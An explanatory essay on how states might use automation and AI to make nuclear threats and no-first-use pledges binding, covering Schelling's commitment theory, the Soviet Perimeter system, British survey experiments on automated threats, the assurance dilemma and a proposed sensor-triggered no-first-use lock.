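# Binding Restraint and Binding Threats: How States Could Commit Themselves Through AI

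## Background: threats, pledges of restraint, and handing either to a machine

A commitment is a pledge about future conduct. States pledge to defend allies, punish invasions, and keep arms treaties, but when the time comes to act, a government may prefer to do something else. One old remedy is precommitment, in which a state acts now to remove a later option or make it less attractive.

Automation offers a more thorough version of that remedy. A state can write its pledge into a machine as a rule and give up the power to change it afterwards. In a threat commitment, the rule guarantees a punishment that leaders would later want to withhold. In a restraint commitment, the rule blocks something that leaders would later want to do, such as strike first or break a treaty. Most of the theory behind both dates from the Cold War, when strategists worried about whether nuclear threats were credible.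 Interest has returned with advances in artificial intelligence (AI).

### Why states find it hard to believe each other

Within a country, courts can usually enforce promises. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Schelling (1960) noted that companies benefit from the right to be sued, though it sounds like a burden, because it lets them borrow from lenders who could take them to court. Such enforcement requires someone who can punish a breach and a way to detect one. No one has that authority over states, and their breaches may stay hidden. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä notes that standard theories of international relations attribute the persistence of war largely to nations' inability to reliably bind themselves to peaceful agreements, even ones they would prefer to fighting.

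Even a sincere promise can be hard to believe. Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner would gladly promise silence, and may mean it, but once free he would have every reason to talk. Both would gain from a binding promise, but neither can find a way to make one. Threats have the same problem. A state may threaten to answer an invasion with nuclear weapons, but if a nuclear-armed enemy invades anyway, carrying out the threat would ruin the state itself.

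A commitment is therefore useful only if it is credible. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States might reassure rivals who fear its lead in AI, calls a commitment credible when adversaries believe that the state will uphold it. A threat is hard to believe when carrying it out would hurt the state far more than backing down. During the Cold War, as Slantchev (2014) recounts in *National Security Strategy*, many Europeans and Americans doubted that the United States would risk nuclear war to save Western Europe. American troops in Europe were partly an answer to those doubts, since a Soviet invasion would have had to kill thousands of them, and Washington could hardly have stayed out after that.

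That American threat was an example of deterrence, which means threatening to stop an act. A parent who tells a child he will get no dessert if he hits his sister is also trying to deter. Compellence means threatening to force an act, as when a landlord shuts off the water until a tenant moves out. Slantchev imagines the United States threatening to strike North Korean power plants unless the country dismantles its nuclear program. He points out that a deterrent threat can go unused for decades, but a compellent threat needs a deadline because otherwise the target can stall forever. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026) argues that compellence is also harder than deterrence, partly because a target that complies has visibly given in.

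Both kinds of threat depend on assurance, the promise that the target won't be punished if it complies. The child has to expect dessert if he behaves, and North Korea has to expect its power plants to stay standing if it disarms.

### The advantage of tied hands

Schelling argued that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself, contrary to the ordinary intuition that a negotiator should keep as many options open as possible. His example is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house, facing a seller who knows it. Suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will pay no more than $16,000, forfeiting $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

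The trick works only if the seller sees the bet and believes it is binding. The third person must also be hard to reach, because otherwise the seller can pay him a small sum to cancel the bet. And if the seller has meanwhile bound himself to accept no less than $19,000, no sale takes place, although both wanted one.

Slantchev gives a numerical example of the military version. Two states in a crisis each choose whether to escalate. If neither does, both score 0. If only one does, it gains 1 and the other loses 1, and if both do, each loses 5. When neither side can commit itself, the outcome Slantchev considers realistic is that each escalates one time in five, so both escalate 4 percent of the time and each side averages −0.2. Now suppose one side destroys its own ability to back down, as armies did by burning the bridges behind them, and the other sees it do so. The other side must then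 choose between losing 5 and losing 1, so it backs down, and the committed side gains 1.

One of Schelling's examples shows how a promise helps in a similar way. One player decides whether to trust, and the other decides whether to exploit that trust. If the first player trusts and the second exploits him, the first loses 1 and the second gains 2. If the second refrains, each gains 1. The first player expects to be exploited, so he withholds trust and both get 0. If the second player can bind himself to refrain, the first trusts him and both gain 1.

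In each game a player gains by giving up an option. A threat commitment removes the option of sparing the other side, while a restraint commitment removes the option of harming it. The threat in Slantchev's crisis left the rival worse off, and the promise in the trust game left the other player better off. Schelling treated threats and promises as two aspects of one tactic, in which a player visibly and irreversibly lowers some of his own payoffs. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a step that makes harming the other side difficult or impossible.

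Schelling also saw the case for restraint between great powers. He wrote that a nation about to acquire an overwhelming surprise-attack weapon may have reason to renounce it, if there is any way to do so, to keep a frightened enemy from striking first. He did not explain how the nation could make this renunciation binding.

### When the bill arrives

Threats and promises also differ in when they lead to losses of money, lives or advantage. A successful threat is never carried out, so it requires little beyond preparation, but a successful promise has to be kept. Schelling concluded that someone who promises more than necessary wastes the excess, whereas someone who threatens with a grenade when tear gas would have been enough loses nothing if the other person complies.

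The proviso matters a great deal when the threat involves a nuclear arsenal rather than a grenade. Suppose the state making the threat gains 1 if its opponent complies and loses Y if it has to carry out the threat. The threat fails with probability P, perhaps because the state has misread its opponent or its message did not get through. On average the threat is then worth (1 − P) − P × Y, compared with 0 for making no threat. If the state would lose a hundred times as much from war as it would gain from compliance, the threat is worth making only when the chance of failure is below 1 in 101.

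Schelling's remedy was to threaten a risk of disaster instead of a certainty. If the opponent would also lose a hundred times what it could gain by defiance, a risk just above 1 in 101 makes defiance a losing choice on average, and the threatener's expected loss if the threat fails drops from 100 to about 1. A machine that always carries out its threat gives up this advantage, though engineers could in principle build chance into its rule.

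A state that has bound itself not to exploit an advantage gives up that advantage for as long as the commitment holds. Its leaders therefore have a constant motive to escape the commitment, while leaders who have made a threat mostly want to escape it at one moment, after the threat has failed.

### What a machine changes

People have long handed their commitments to others. Schelling mentions extortionists who employ sadists to do their collecting, and trucks with signs warning that the driver cannot control the lock. Slantchev's peaceful example of automatic retaliation is the procedure some countries have for imposing import tariffs when another country subsidizes its exports. But human agents can lose their nerve or accept new orders. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a computer will carry out a nuclear launch even if it would be irrational or disastrous, unless its programmers have told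 it to weigh such things. Their survey experiments in Britain give this argument some support.

An automated commitment needs four parts:

- a rule that fixes what will happen and in which circumstances;
- sensors that establish whether those circumstances have arisen;
- an actuator, meaning the equipment that carries out the rule;
- a barrier to override, which stops the state's own leaders from switching the system off or rewriting the rule.

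In a threat system, the actuator launches missiles or imposes some other penalty, whereas in a restraint system it would block an action, for example by not passing on a launch order that breaks the rule. The restraint system's sensors would have to monitor the state's own orders as well as events abroad.

Schelling advised anyone making a threat to tie it to visible acts, since an opponent will expect the threatener to use any room for interpretation. A rule about what an enemy intends would therefore be nearly useless. Sensors pose a harder problem, because a warning system sensitive enough to catch a real attack will sometimes react to a harmless event, such as a satellite falling into the atmosphere. Slantchev concludes that sound judgment will generally require a human, and that the system is then no longer fully automatic.

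Designers must also choose what happens when communications fail. American bombers that stayed airborne during the Cold War followed a fail-safe procedure. In a crisis they flew to holding points outside Soviet territory and went home unless they received an explicit order to attack. The Soviet Union built a system in which a loss of communications could lead to a launch.

### Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand"

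Soviet planners feared that an American first strike (an opening attack meant to prevent or severely limit retaliation) could kill the country's leaders before they gave any order. Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand, was their answer. The American nuclear analyst Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, described it after interviewing Russians who had designed and operated it. Gizmodo reproduces a later account from the magazine *Wired*. Together with newer scholarship, the two give this sequence:

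1. In a crisis the General Staff, the highest Soviet military body, switches the system on. According to Blair it does so by radioing a bunker part of the codes that unlock the missiles, which lower ranks normally do not have.
2. Sensors look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. Schwartz and Horowitz list radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors, and Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, adds light.
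3. If the sensors find an explosion, the system checks its links to the General Staff. If a link still works, and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour passes with no further sign of attack, the system shuts down, on the premise that living officials can order any counterattack.
4. If the links are dead, launch authority passes immediately to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
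5. The launch order goes out to special command rockets as far as 600 miles away. During a flight of about 30 minutes they transmit the order directly to the nuclear missiles, which can fire without any action by their own crews.

The Soviet military rehearsed the last step on November 13, 1984. A command rocket flew from the Kapustin Yar test site and relayed the launch order to an intercontinental missile in Kazakhstan, which launched toward Kamchatka. West Hawaii Today (2012) reports that Perimeter went on combat duty in 1985, while *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) cites the Russian defense ministry as saying it entered service in 1986.

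It remains uncertain how much the people in the bunker could decide. Blair wrote that a small team carried out certain mechanical procedures and that everything else was automated. The later account, which gives the person on duty real authority over the launch, relies heavily on Valery Yarynich, a former colonel who helped build the system. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reports that he spoke at length with the *Wired* author. Official Russian sources have disclosed almost nothing to settle this. If Yarynich's version is right, Perimeter automated the transfer of authority but left the decision to launch to a human being.

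Perimeter therefore had a rule, sensors and an actuator, but only a weak barrier to override. The General Staff could leave it switched off, and leaders who were alive and in contact kept every choice, including not retaliating. The system addressed the worry that the leaders might be killed and unable to strike back, but not the worry that surviving leaders might be unwilling to.

The Soviet government did not advertise Perimeter, although a threat can deter only people who know about it. Decades earlier, before Perimeter existed, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had told Americans that in a fight over Berlin the rockets would fly automatically. Some of Perimeter's builders gave another reason for the system, which WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes from the *Wired* article. Because retaliation was certain in any case, Soviet leaders facing an ambiguous warning had less reason to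 launch in haste. This purpose resembles restraint, but nothing in the system prevented those leaders from launching first.

No state is publicly known to have automated a restraint pledge of the kind described here. Patell and Guest survey technical mechanisms that might hold a state to such a pledge, but class them as speculative, partly because they depend on technology that does not yet exist. The United States, China, Britain and France have each made some public commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but these promises about machines still depend on people to keep them. The Soviet Union's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first also had no machinery to enforce it, and Russia dropped the pledge from its military doctrine in 1993. The commander of Russia's rocket forces confirmed in a 2011 newspaper interview that Perimeter was still on duty.

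## How an automated threat becomes believable, and why it still needs a promise

When a state threatens a nuclear-armed rival with nuclear weapons, others may suspect it is bluffing. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, had the same doubt about his own ally and asked whether the United States would really trade New York for Paris.

Political scientists disagree about how much nuclear threats can achieve beyond protecting the state that makes them. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, whom Schwartz and Horowitz cite, found little statistical or historical evidence that they achieve more. Others follow Schelling, who thought that a state could win by raising the risk of a war that neither side wants. In *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of their paper, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) describe his example of two mountain climbers roped together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because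 both would die, but one can edge toward the drop until the danger of slipping frightens the other into giving way.

### Taking the decision away from people

In the simplest model, a target loses C if it gives in to a threat. If it defies the threat, it is punished with probability p and loses L if punished. A target that minimizes its expected loss gives in when p × L is greater than C. Nuclear weapons make L enormous, but the prospect of retaliation pulls p toward zero.

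A leader can try to raise p by making the threat in public, so that backing down would be humiliating, by putting missiles on high alert, or by letting lower-ranking officers launch. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that with all these methods, someone who knows what will follow must still decide to fire. Automation removes that person from the decision. They quote the political scientist Dan Reiter, who writes that "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal."

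People still have to build such a system, switch it on and refrain from overriding it. The target's estimate of p therefore depends on whether it believes that they have done all this. Call that belief b. If m is the chance that a working machine would fire when the target crosses the line, and h is the chance that human leaders would, then

p = b × m + (1 − b) × h

Suppose the target thinks that human leaders would fire 5 percent of the time and a machine 95 percent of the time. If the target sees a 20 percent chance that the machine is real, active and beyond recall, p is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 23 percent. The risk has more than quadrupled, although the target still thinks the machine is probably a bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz make the same point without the arithmetic. Their argument holds if the claim is even somewhat believable, which at a minimum means that the target gives it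 some chance of being true.

### Believing in the machine

Raising b is not easy. Political leaders hate to give up control over grave decisions, and everyone knows it. A claim to have handed nuclear weapons to a computer is therefore suspicious, and the more dangerous the system sounds, the more reason there is to doubt that any leader has switched it on. Automating the threat changes the question from whether a leader would fire to whether a leader would have built the system and left it running.

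Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) add in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a commentary on their study, that a state which can gain from such a system can also gain from pretending to have one, since a bluff brings the benefits without the danger. A state that does have the system cannot safely prove it by publishing the source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in the code.

The state could also try to persuade the target by demonstrating the system, announcing it publicly and so staking its leader's reputation on the claim, or telling the target in private. The target's spies might confirm the story. A government that is losing a war or an autocrat who distrusts his generals might plausibly gamble on automation, but few people would believe that a state had taken such a risk over something minor. A state might also prefer to hint, much as Washington does about whether it would defend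 Taiwan, and rely partly on the target's uncertainty.

A demonstration can show that the machine is able to launch, but it can hardly show that nobody is able to stop it. When the Soviet military tested Perimeter's command rocket in 1984, for example, the flight showed that a rocket could relay an order, but not who could cancel one. An override may be a hidden switch, a second code or an engineer who can disable the machine by hand, so the target would largely have to trust that none exists.

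### The Estonia experiments

Schwartz and Horowitz registered their hypotheses in advance and tested their argument with three surveys in Britain. Their scenario is set in 2030. The war between Russia and Ukraine formally ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin is still in power, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at military or civilian targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

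In the first survey, one group of respondents read that Putin would make the final decision, and that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed his order to the Russian military. A second group read that Russia's artificial intelligence systems would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or a deployment of strike aircraft. They also read that a computer would make the final decision, and that the intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on. Both groups then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and said whether Britain should join in crossing it.

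The second survey left out the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real system might well have an override. The third survey used the second's wording with members of Parliament (MPs). Because so few MPs were available, Schwartz and Horowitz showed each one both versions, in random order.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
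| Respondents | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
| Versions each person read | one | one | both |
| Statement that a computer, not Putin, decides | yes | no | no |
| Perceived chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher with automation | higher with automation | about 39 percent either way |
| Support for crossing the line | lower with automation | lower, but not significantly | about 9 points lower with automation |
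| Perceived chance of a launch by mistake | over 13 points higher with automation | higher with automation | no significant difference |

In the 2023 survey, 20 percent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9 percent of those who read about the human one. Even so, 42 to 47 percent supported crossing it, depending on the version they read. Schwartz and Horowitz attribute this partly to Britain's treaty obligation to defend Estonia and partly to a suspicion that Russia was bluffing.

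*Out of the Loop* also predicted that automation would make Britons feel more threatened, readier to spend on defense and more attached to Britain's own nuclear weapons, all of which would hurt Russia in the long term. The automated threat's effect on these attitudes did not differ significantly from the human-controlled threat's, perhaps because any explicit nuclear threat already pushes them close to their limits. The automated threat did raise all three compared with a vaguer Russian warning that another group of respondents read.

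The MPs' answers are the hardest to interpret. Reading about the automated system made them about nine points less willing to cross the line. If the wording made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in fifty. Yet they thought a Russian launch was no more likely with the system than without it.

Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when a novel machine was involved, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. This explanation holds only if MPs dislike not knowing the odds, because to someone who goes strictly by averages, an uncertain estimate of 39 percent is no worse than a confident one. Alternatively, MPs may have thought it easier to justify to voters why they had backed down if they could point to something unprecedented. In that case the machine helped Russia mainly by giving British politicians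 an excuse, rather than by tying Putin's hands.

Of the three surveys, only the one from 2023 shows the whole sequence that the theory predicts, in which respondents find the threat more believable and then become more willing to back down. It was also the only one to state explicitly that a computer would decide. The weaker result in 2024 might mean that it matters a great deal whether respondents believe no one can override the computer, but the evidence is thin. The two surveys used different people, and a significant result in only one of them does not establish that the two effects differ.

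### What a survey like this can show

No state has ever publicly made an automated nuclear threat to win a crisis, so there is no historical record to study. An experiment partly fills this gap by randomly assigning members of the public to read differently worded versions of a text, so that differences between the groups' answers reflect the wording and not, say, the readers' politics.

The surveys measure what people say about a story they have just read, not what a cabinet would do with missiles on alert. Respondents had nothing to lose by sounding brave or cautious. They also had no reason to doubt that the machine existed, because its existence was part of the story. In the formula above, Schwartz and Horowitz set b close to 1. That was a sensible way to isolate the effect of automation, but it leaves out the step where a real attempt would be most likely to fail, which is convincing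 an adversary that the machine exists.

The public's answers still matter somewhat for policy because leaders pay attention to voters. Schwartz and Horowitz cite experiments in which members of the Israeli parliament were more willing to use force when the public favored it. *Atomic Responsiveness*, a survey experiment on British parliamentarians and on British and American officials, found that high public support made them notably more willing to endorse nuclear first use against non-nuclear adversaries. None of these experiments shows that a government would give in because its voters were frightened.

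In their commentary, Schwartz and Horowitz call the 9- to 13-point changes they found "meaningful but modest" and note that many respondents did not change their views. A state that automated its arsenal because of these results would take an enormous risk for a moderate shift in its opponents' opinions.

### The other half of a threat

For a threat to work, the target must expect punishment if it defies and also be assured that it will be spared if it complies. Schelling's example was a gunman who says "One more step and I shoot." If the listener expects to be shot even if he stops, the threat gives him no reason to stop.

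Let r be the chance that the target suffers the punishment even after complying. The target should now give in when (p − r) × L is greater than C. If p and r are both 100 percent, the threat is fully credible but gives the target no reason to comply.

In the Estonia results from the 2023 survey, automation raised the perceived chance of a nuclear launch by 12.3 points if NATO crossed the line. It also raised the perceived chance that Russia would launch by mistake, even if NATO did not cross the line, by more than 13 points. On average, then, p and r rose by about the same amount, and the difference between them barely changed. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of accidents might itself encourage a target to back down. But that fear is a reason to back down only if doing so would get the system switched off, or at least calm the crisis in which mistakes are most likely.

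### Power makes threats stronger and promises weaker

The United States is the world's strongest military power and has a record of using force, yet its threats often fail. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, gives success rates of 18, 29 and 31 percent from different counts. One possible reason is that targets doubt that complying would keep them safe.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), argue that military power makes a state's threats easier to believe but the promises that go with them harder to believe. A stronger state is more likely to win a war, but it can also more easily come back with another demand. They argue that a strong state can make its promises more believable by building a reputation for restraint, which it does by keeping to its past bargains.

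They tested the idea in March 2018 on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Respondents played a policy adviser in a scenario set in 2025. China demands that the United States recognize its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus, and threatens "active measures" if Washington refuses. American experts interpret the phrase to mean provocations against US forces in the East China Sea.

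Cebul and colleagues randomly varied whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region. They also randomly varied whether China had respected a 2020 deal that divided another disputed island group between China and Vietnam, or had since pressed Vietnam for more. Respondents then rated how likely China was to act if the United States refused the demand, and how likely it was to challenge US forces later even if the United States accepted.

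Respondents rated the credibility of the threat and the promise on a five-point scale. Chinese superiority raised the threat's rating by about 0.40 points and lowered the promise's by about 0.18. A record of restraint raised the promise's rating by about 0.34 points, had no detectable effect on the threat's, and made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist the demand.

In the experiment, Chinese superiority still made respondents less willing to resist overall, because it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the promise. Cebul and colleagues suspect that more power could have the opposite effect for a state whose threats everyone already believes, since it could add little to the threat and might still damage the promise. They did not test such a case, though a working nuclear machine would resemble one. Their study also has the usual limits of a survey about a made-up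 crisis, and its respondents were members of the public, although the results were similar among those who more closely resembled policymakers.

### The assurance dilemma

Pauly calls the underlying problem the assurance dilemma: the steps a state takes to make its threat more believable tend to make its promise less believable. He lists several reasons a target might expect punishment even after giving in.

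- The threat may be cover for an attack that the other side has already decided on. In 1941 Japan went on negotiating with the United States after choosing war.
- One punishment may serve several demands, so that conceding on one brings no relief. South Africa's government concluded in the 1980s that giving way on nuclear weapons would not end sanctions that were also aimed at apartheid.
- The state making the threat may have partners who can do harm on their own account and want more than it does.
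- The concession may reveal something that makes the other side angrier or greedier.

To address these fears, he suggests that a state can attach separate punishments to separate demands, keep its more hawkish partners away from the bargaining, and show the target how much it already knows.

Libya is Pauly's most vivid case. Muammar Qaddafi's government had pursued nuclear weapons for decades despite sanctions and American air strikes, and it agreed to abandon them in December 2003, nine months after the United States invaded Iraq. Pauly's chronology complicates the common view that Saddam Hussein's fate frightened Qaddafi into the agreement. Secret talks with Britain and the United States had begun before the invasion, and the invasion made Qaddafi worry that the talks were a trap. He feared that admitting to a weapons program would give Washington a case for attacking him too.

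In October 2003, American and British intelligence officers intercepted a ship bound for Libya with centrifuge parts for enriching uranium. They told the Libyans privately instead of announcing the discovery, and Qaddafi's son later said that their discretion had reassured his father. The two governments also kept Israel and some of Washington's hard-liners out of the talks. Libya let inspectors in and, by early December, had admitted that it wanted nuclear weapons. Then American troops captured Saddam Hussein. Fear alone should have hurried Qaddafi, but he balked and asked for assurances that he would not be next. The British prime minister, Tony Blair, spoke with him by telephone for half an hour, and Libya announced its decision on December 19.

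Eight years later, American and British air power helped rebels overthrow Qaddafi, who died in the uprising. Britain had signed a letter in 2006 promising not to use force against Libya. According to the memoirs that Pauly consulted, President Barack Obama and his advisers were thinking about an imminent massacre when they debated whether to intervene, and the 2003 bargain barely came up.

Much of Pauly's account of the talks comes from American and British participants, who had reason to admire their own diplomacy, and nobody knows what became of the Libyan government's archives. The Libyan case doesn't show that threats were unimportant, since sanctions had been hurting the country for years. Pauly also reports an episode that goes against his theory. In 2003 Iran scaled back its nuclear weapons program under the shock of the Iraq invasion, although nobody had offered it any assurance.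 A frightening enough threat can sometimes work without much of a promise, but Iran's concessions were partial and secret, and it continued some research.

### Could one rule carry both the threat and the promise?

A coded threat can seem to include a promise to spare a target that complies. A machine set to launch when NATO aircraft attack does nothing when they stay at home. It has no resentment to act on, and its demands don't grow because a concession has made the other side look weak. Pauly remarks that the dilemma would ease if a threat lost its force automatically once the target complied. He gives the example of an 1890 American tariff law that put Hawaiian sugar planters at a disadvantage to growers in the United States, who received a subsidy. Pauly regards the law as pressure on the islands to accept annexation. If Hawaii joined the United States, its planters would also qualify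 for the subsidy, and the disadvantage would end automatically.

For this to work with a weapon, the target would have to believe both that the machine will fire if the target crosses the line and that it won't fire otherwise. A test launch may help show that the machine fires when triggered, but no period without a launch, however long, can prove that it has no other triggers.

Deterrence is easier to automate because the target complies by doing nothing, so the sensors have nothing to detect. A machine that tries to compel a state to act would have to recognize when the state has complied. Iraq secretly destroyed its banned weapons in 1991, along with many of the records, and then could not convince inspectors that it had. A computer with the same evidence would have had the same trouble verifying this. An order to call off an attack may also fail to arrive in time. In 1940 a German commander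 threatened to bomb Rotterdam unless it surrendered. The city surrendered, but his order to cancel the raid reached the air base too late, and the bombers dropped sixty tons of explosives.

Ransomware may be the closest thing to an automated coercive threat that many people have faced. In May 2017 hackers linked to North Korea released WannaCry, a virus that locked the files on some 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 to unlock them. The threat was believable because the software had already carried it out. Yet after a week only about 300 victims had paid, or just over one in a thousand. Many doubted that paying would get their files back, and Pauly reports that the hackers did make little effort to restore them. The virus automated the punishment, but restoring the files still depended on people the victims had no reason to trust.

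If leaders can override the system and cancel a launch, they can spare a target that has given in, which makes the promise more believable. But the target may then expect them to cancel a launch that it has provoked, which makes the threat less believable. Engineers could try a lock that disables the override only when the sensors signal a breach, so that leaders could stand the system down before then, for instance as part of a settlement. Leaders could also stand it down if they saw the target about to cross the line, though, and the target would know that. A false alarm would also close the lock, leaving leaders unable to cancel the launch.

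Even a machine that worked perfectly would not stop a state from making new demands later. Suppose NATO stays out of Estonia and the machine, as promised, does nothing. Russia could then invade Latvia and load a new red line into the same system, now with a better reputation for keeping its word. Respondents in the islands survey judged this kind of danger when they estimated whether China would challenge American forces after getting what it wanted. A rule that nobody could rewrite would prevent the new demand, but it would also prevent the two sides from removing the old threat after settling their dispute.

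The rule also covers only the machine that runs it. A state with an automated launcher would still have missiles that its leaders could fire by hand, and perhaps a second automated system that it had not disclosed. Its leaders could no longer spare a target that defied them, but they could still strike one that complied. To make the promise as firm as the threat, the state would also have to put its other weapons under a rule that blocked its leaders' orders to attack.

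## Automating a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first

A state that pledges no first use promises to use nuclear weapons only in reply to a nuclear attack. A machine could enforce this pledge by blocking leaders' orders to attack first. China and India have made the pledge to the whole world, but only in words.

### Two pledges and their doubters

On October 16, 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, China pledged never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, at any time or in any circumstances. It has repeated that pledge ever since. India adopted its own no-first-use pledge after its 1998 tests. Its 2003 doctrine limits nuclear retaliation to nuclear attacks on Indian territory or on Indian forces anywhere, except that it keeps open a nuclear response to a major biological or chemical attack. In October 2026 an Indian delegate restated the policy at the United Nations. The Indian Awaaz's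 *India Reiterates Offer to Make Its Nuclear No-First-Use Commitment* (2026) reports that the delegate again offered to write it into a multilateral legal agreement.

The United States, Russia, Britain, France and Pakistan all keep the option of using nuclear weapons first. In August 2026 Pentagon officials previewed guidance that would emphasize tactical nuclear weapons and limited strikes in regional wars. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) asks whether threats to start a nuclear war will become central to American regional defense. The guidance would also reportedly put less weight on destroying an enemy's nuclear forces before they can launch. The United States could therefore rely more on first use, possibly of a single small weapon on a battlefield, while becoming less able to carry out a disarming first strike.

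The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. Their declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeats the old formula that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promises a dialogue on nuclear risks. It does not include a promise not to use nuclear weapons first or mention AI. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) note in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that the leaders gave no time frame for the dialogue.

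Rivals doubt no-first-use pledges because the pledges are easy to make and the Soviet precedent is bad. Warsaw Pact records that came to light after German reunification included plans for early nuclear use in a European war, although Moscow had promised in 1982 not to go first. In 2005 a Chinese general, Zhu Chenghu, told foreign journalists that China might answer an American conventional attack with nuclear weapons, though he called this his personal view. China has since built up its arsenal, and the US Defense Department thinks China wants to be able to launch on warning, before any enemy warhead has landed. India's defense minister said in 2019 that the future of his country's pledge "depends on the circumstances."

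Some of this doubt may be mistaken. Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, attributes the state of nuclear relations between China and the United States more to widening gaps in perception than to deliberate strategy. If China does mean to keep its pledge, it has no good way to prove that, and a lock on first use that foreigners could inspect might help.

### Building the lock

In 1987 the engineer Eric Drexler observed that defense had always required weapons also useful for attack. He proposed "active shields," weapons with built-in constraints that limit or prevent their offensive use. Patell and Guest take up the idea. A weapon that can fire only after enemy aggression cannot deliver a first strike, whatever its owner later decides.

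A nuclear version that enforced no first use might work like this:

1. **Default.** Every warhead stays inert until it receives two codes, one from the country's leaders and one from a separate certification system.
2. **Trigger.** The certification system issues its code only after a nuclear weapon has exploded on the state's territory or among its forces. A state that protects allies would add their territory.
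3. **Certification.** Several independent networks look for the explosion, for example with seismic stations, satellites that detect the flash, and instruments that sample the air for radioactive debris. The code goes out when enough of them agree.
4. **Unlocking.** The second code gives leaders back the choice that they have now. They can fire, wait or do nothing, and after a set period the lock closes again.
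5. **Override.** Leaders can always decline to fire, but they cannot supply the second code by hand. They can change the rule only after long public notice.

The sensors would be much like Perimeter's. Perimeter could respond to an explosion by passing launch authority down to a bunker, but this system would only permit the leaders to act.

An explosion is much easier to identify than an attack in general, so it makes a good trigger for opening the lock. But waiting for one rules out launching on warning, and incoming warheads could destroy missiles in their silos before the lock opened. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads were on high alert on ballistic missiles at the start of 2026, according to Beijing Bulletin's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026). States would find the lock hardest to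 accept on these weapons. Submarines can survive an attack, but the second code would have to reach them under water.

The designer must also decide what happens if the certification system stops transmitting. If the lock then stays shut, an enemy could disarm the country by destroying the system. If the lock opens, the country's own leaders could unlock their weapons by cutting the link to the system.

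India's pledge would be harder to automate than China's because it makes an exception for biological and chemical attacks. It can take months to establish whether an epidemic is natural, accidental or deliberate, and sometimes no one ever does. India would have to narrow its promise to terms a machine could apply or accept a much vaguer trigger.

### What would make a rival trust it

Patell and Guest set three requirements for active shields. Other states must be confident that a weapon has the constraint and that its owner cannot remove the constraint or build replacements without it. The constrained weapons must make up a large enough share of the arsenal. The system should also be hard for the owner or an enemy to deceive.

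The share of an arsenal that must be locked depends on the pledge. A first strike against a major nuclear power would need many warheads, so locking most of the arsenal might be enough to prevent one. First use takes only one warhead, so a no-first-use lock would have to cover practically every weapon. Inspecting the locked weapons cannot prove that no others exist.

The owner may want to fake an attack to open the lock, and an enemy may want to hide a real attack to keep it shut. Suppose that *n* sensor networks watch for an explosion and the lock opens only if at least *k* of them report one. The owner has to corrupt *k* networks to open the lock falsely, while the enemy has to silence *n* − *k* + 1 to keep it closed. With five networks and a threshold of three, each has to defeat three. If the designer raises the threshold to four, the owner has to corrupt four, but the enemy has to silence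 only two. The two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so with a fixed set of sensors, more protection against one side means less against the other.

Ordinary malfunctions matter less. If each of five independent networks misses a real explosion one time in ten, a three-of-five rule fails to open the lock less than 1 percent of the time. If each network reports a false explosion one time in a thousand, the rule opens the lock by mistake about one time in a hundred million. These figures do not apply to deliberate interference, which could make several networks fail together.

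Patell and Guest suggest that jamming a signal is often easier than forging a properly authenticated one, which favors the enemy. For instruments that measure physical effects, such as seismic sensors, they think that creating a false reading may be easier than suppressing a true one, which favors the owner. The owner's crudest trick would be to explode its own bomb in a remote area and blame a rival. Seismic stations could confirm the explosion but not whose bomb it was. Analyzing the debris might show that, but a country under real attack would not have time to wait for the results.

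Governments would find it hard to agree on which sensors to use. Patell and Guest expect each government to push for conditions that it privately knows how to fake. A state under attack would not let its attacker's sensors block its response, so neutral countries that both sides trust would probably have to run some of the networks.

### Geofencing, a simpler constraint

Some constraints don't require a system to judge who attacked whom. Geofencing, for example, restricts where a weapon can operate, so the system only has to establish the weapon's location. Patell and Guest describe a Minuteman III, an American long-range missile, that disables itself on entering a particular adversary's airspace even though its target is within range. They expect such a rule to be easier to agree on and harder to fool.

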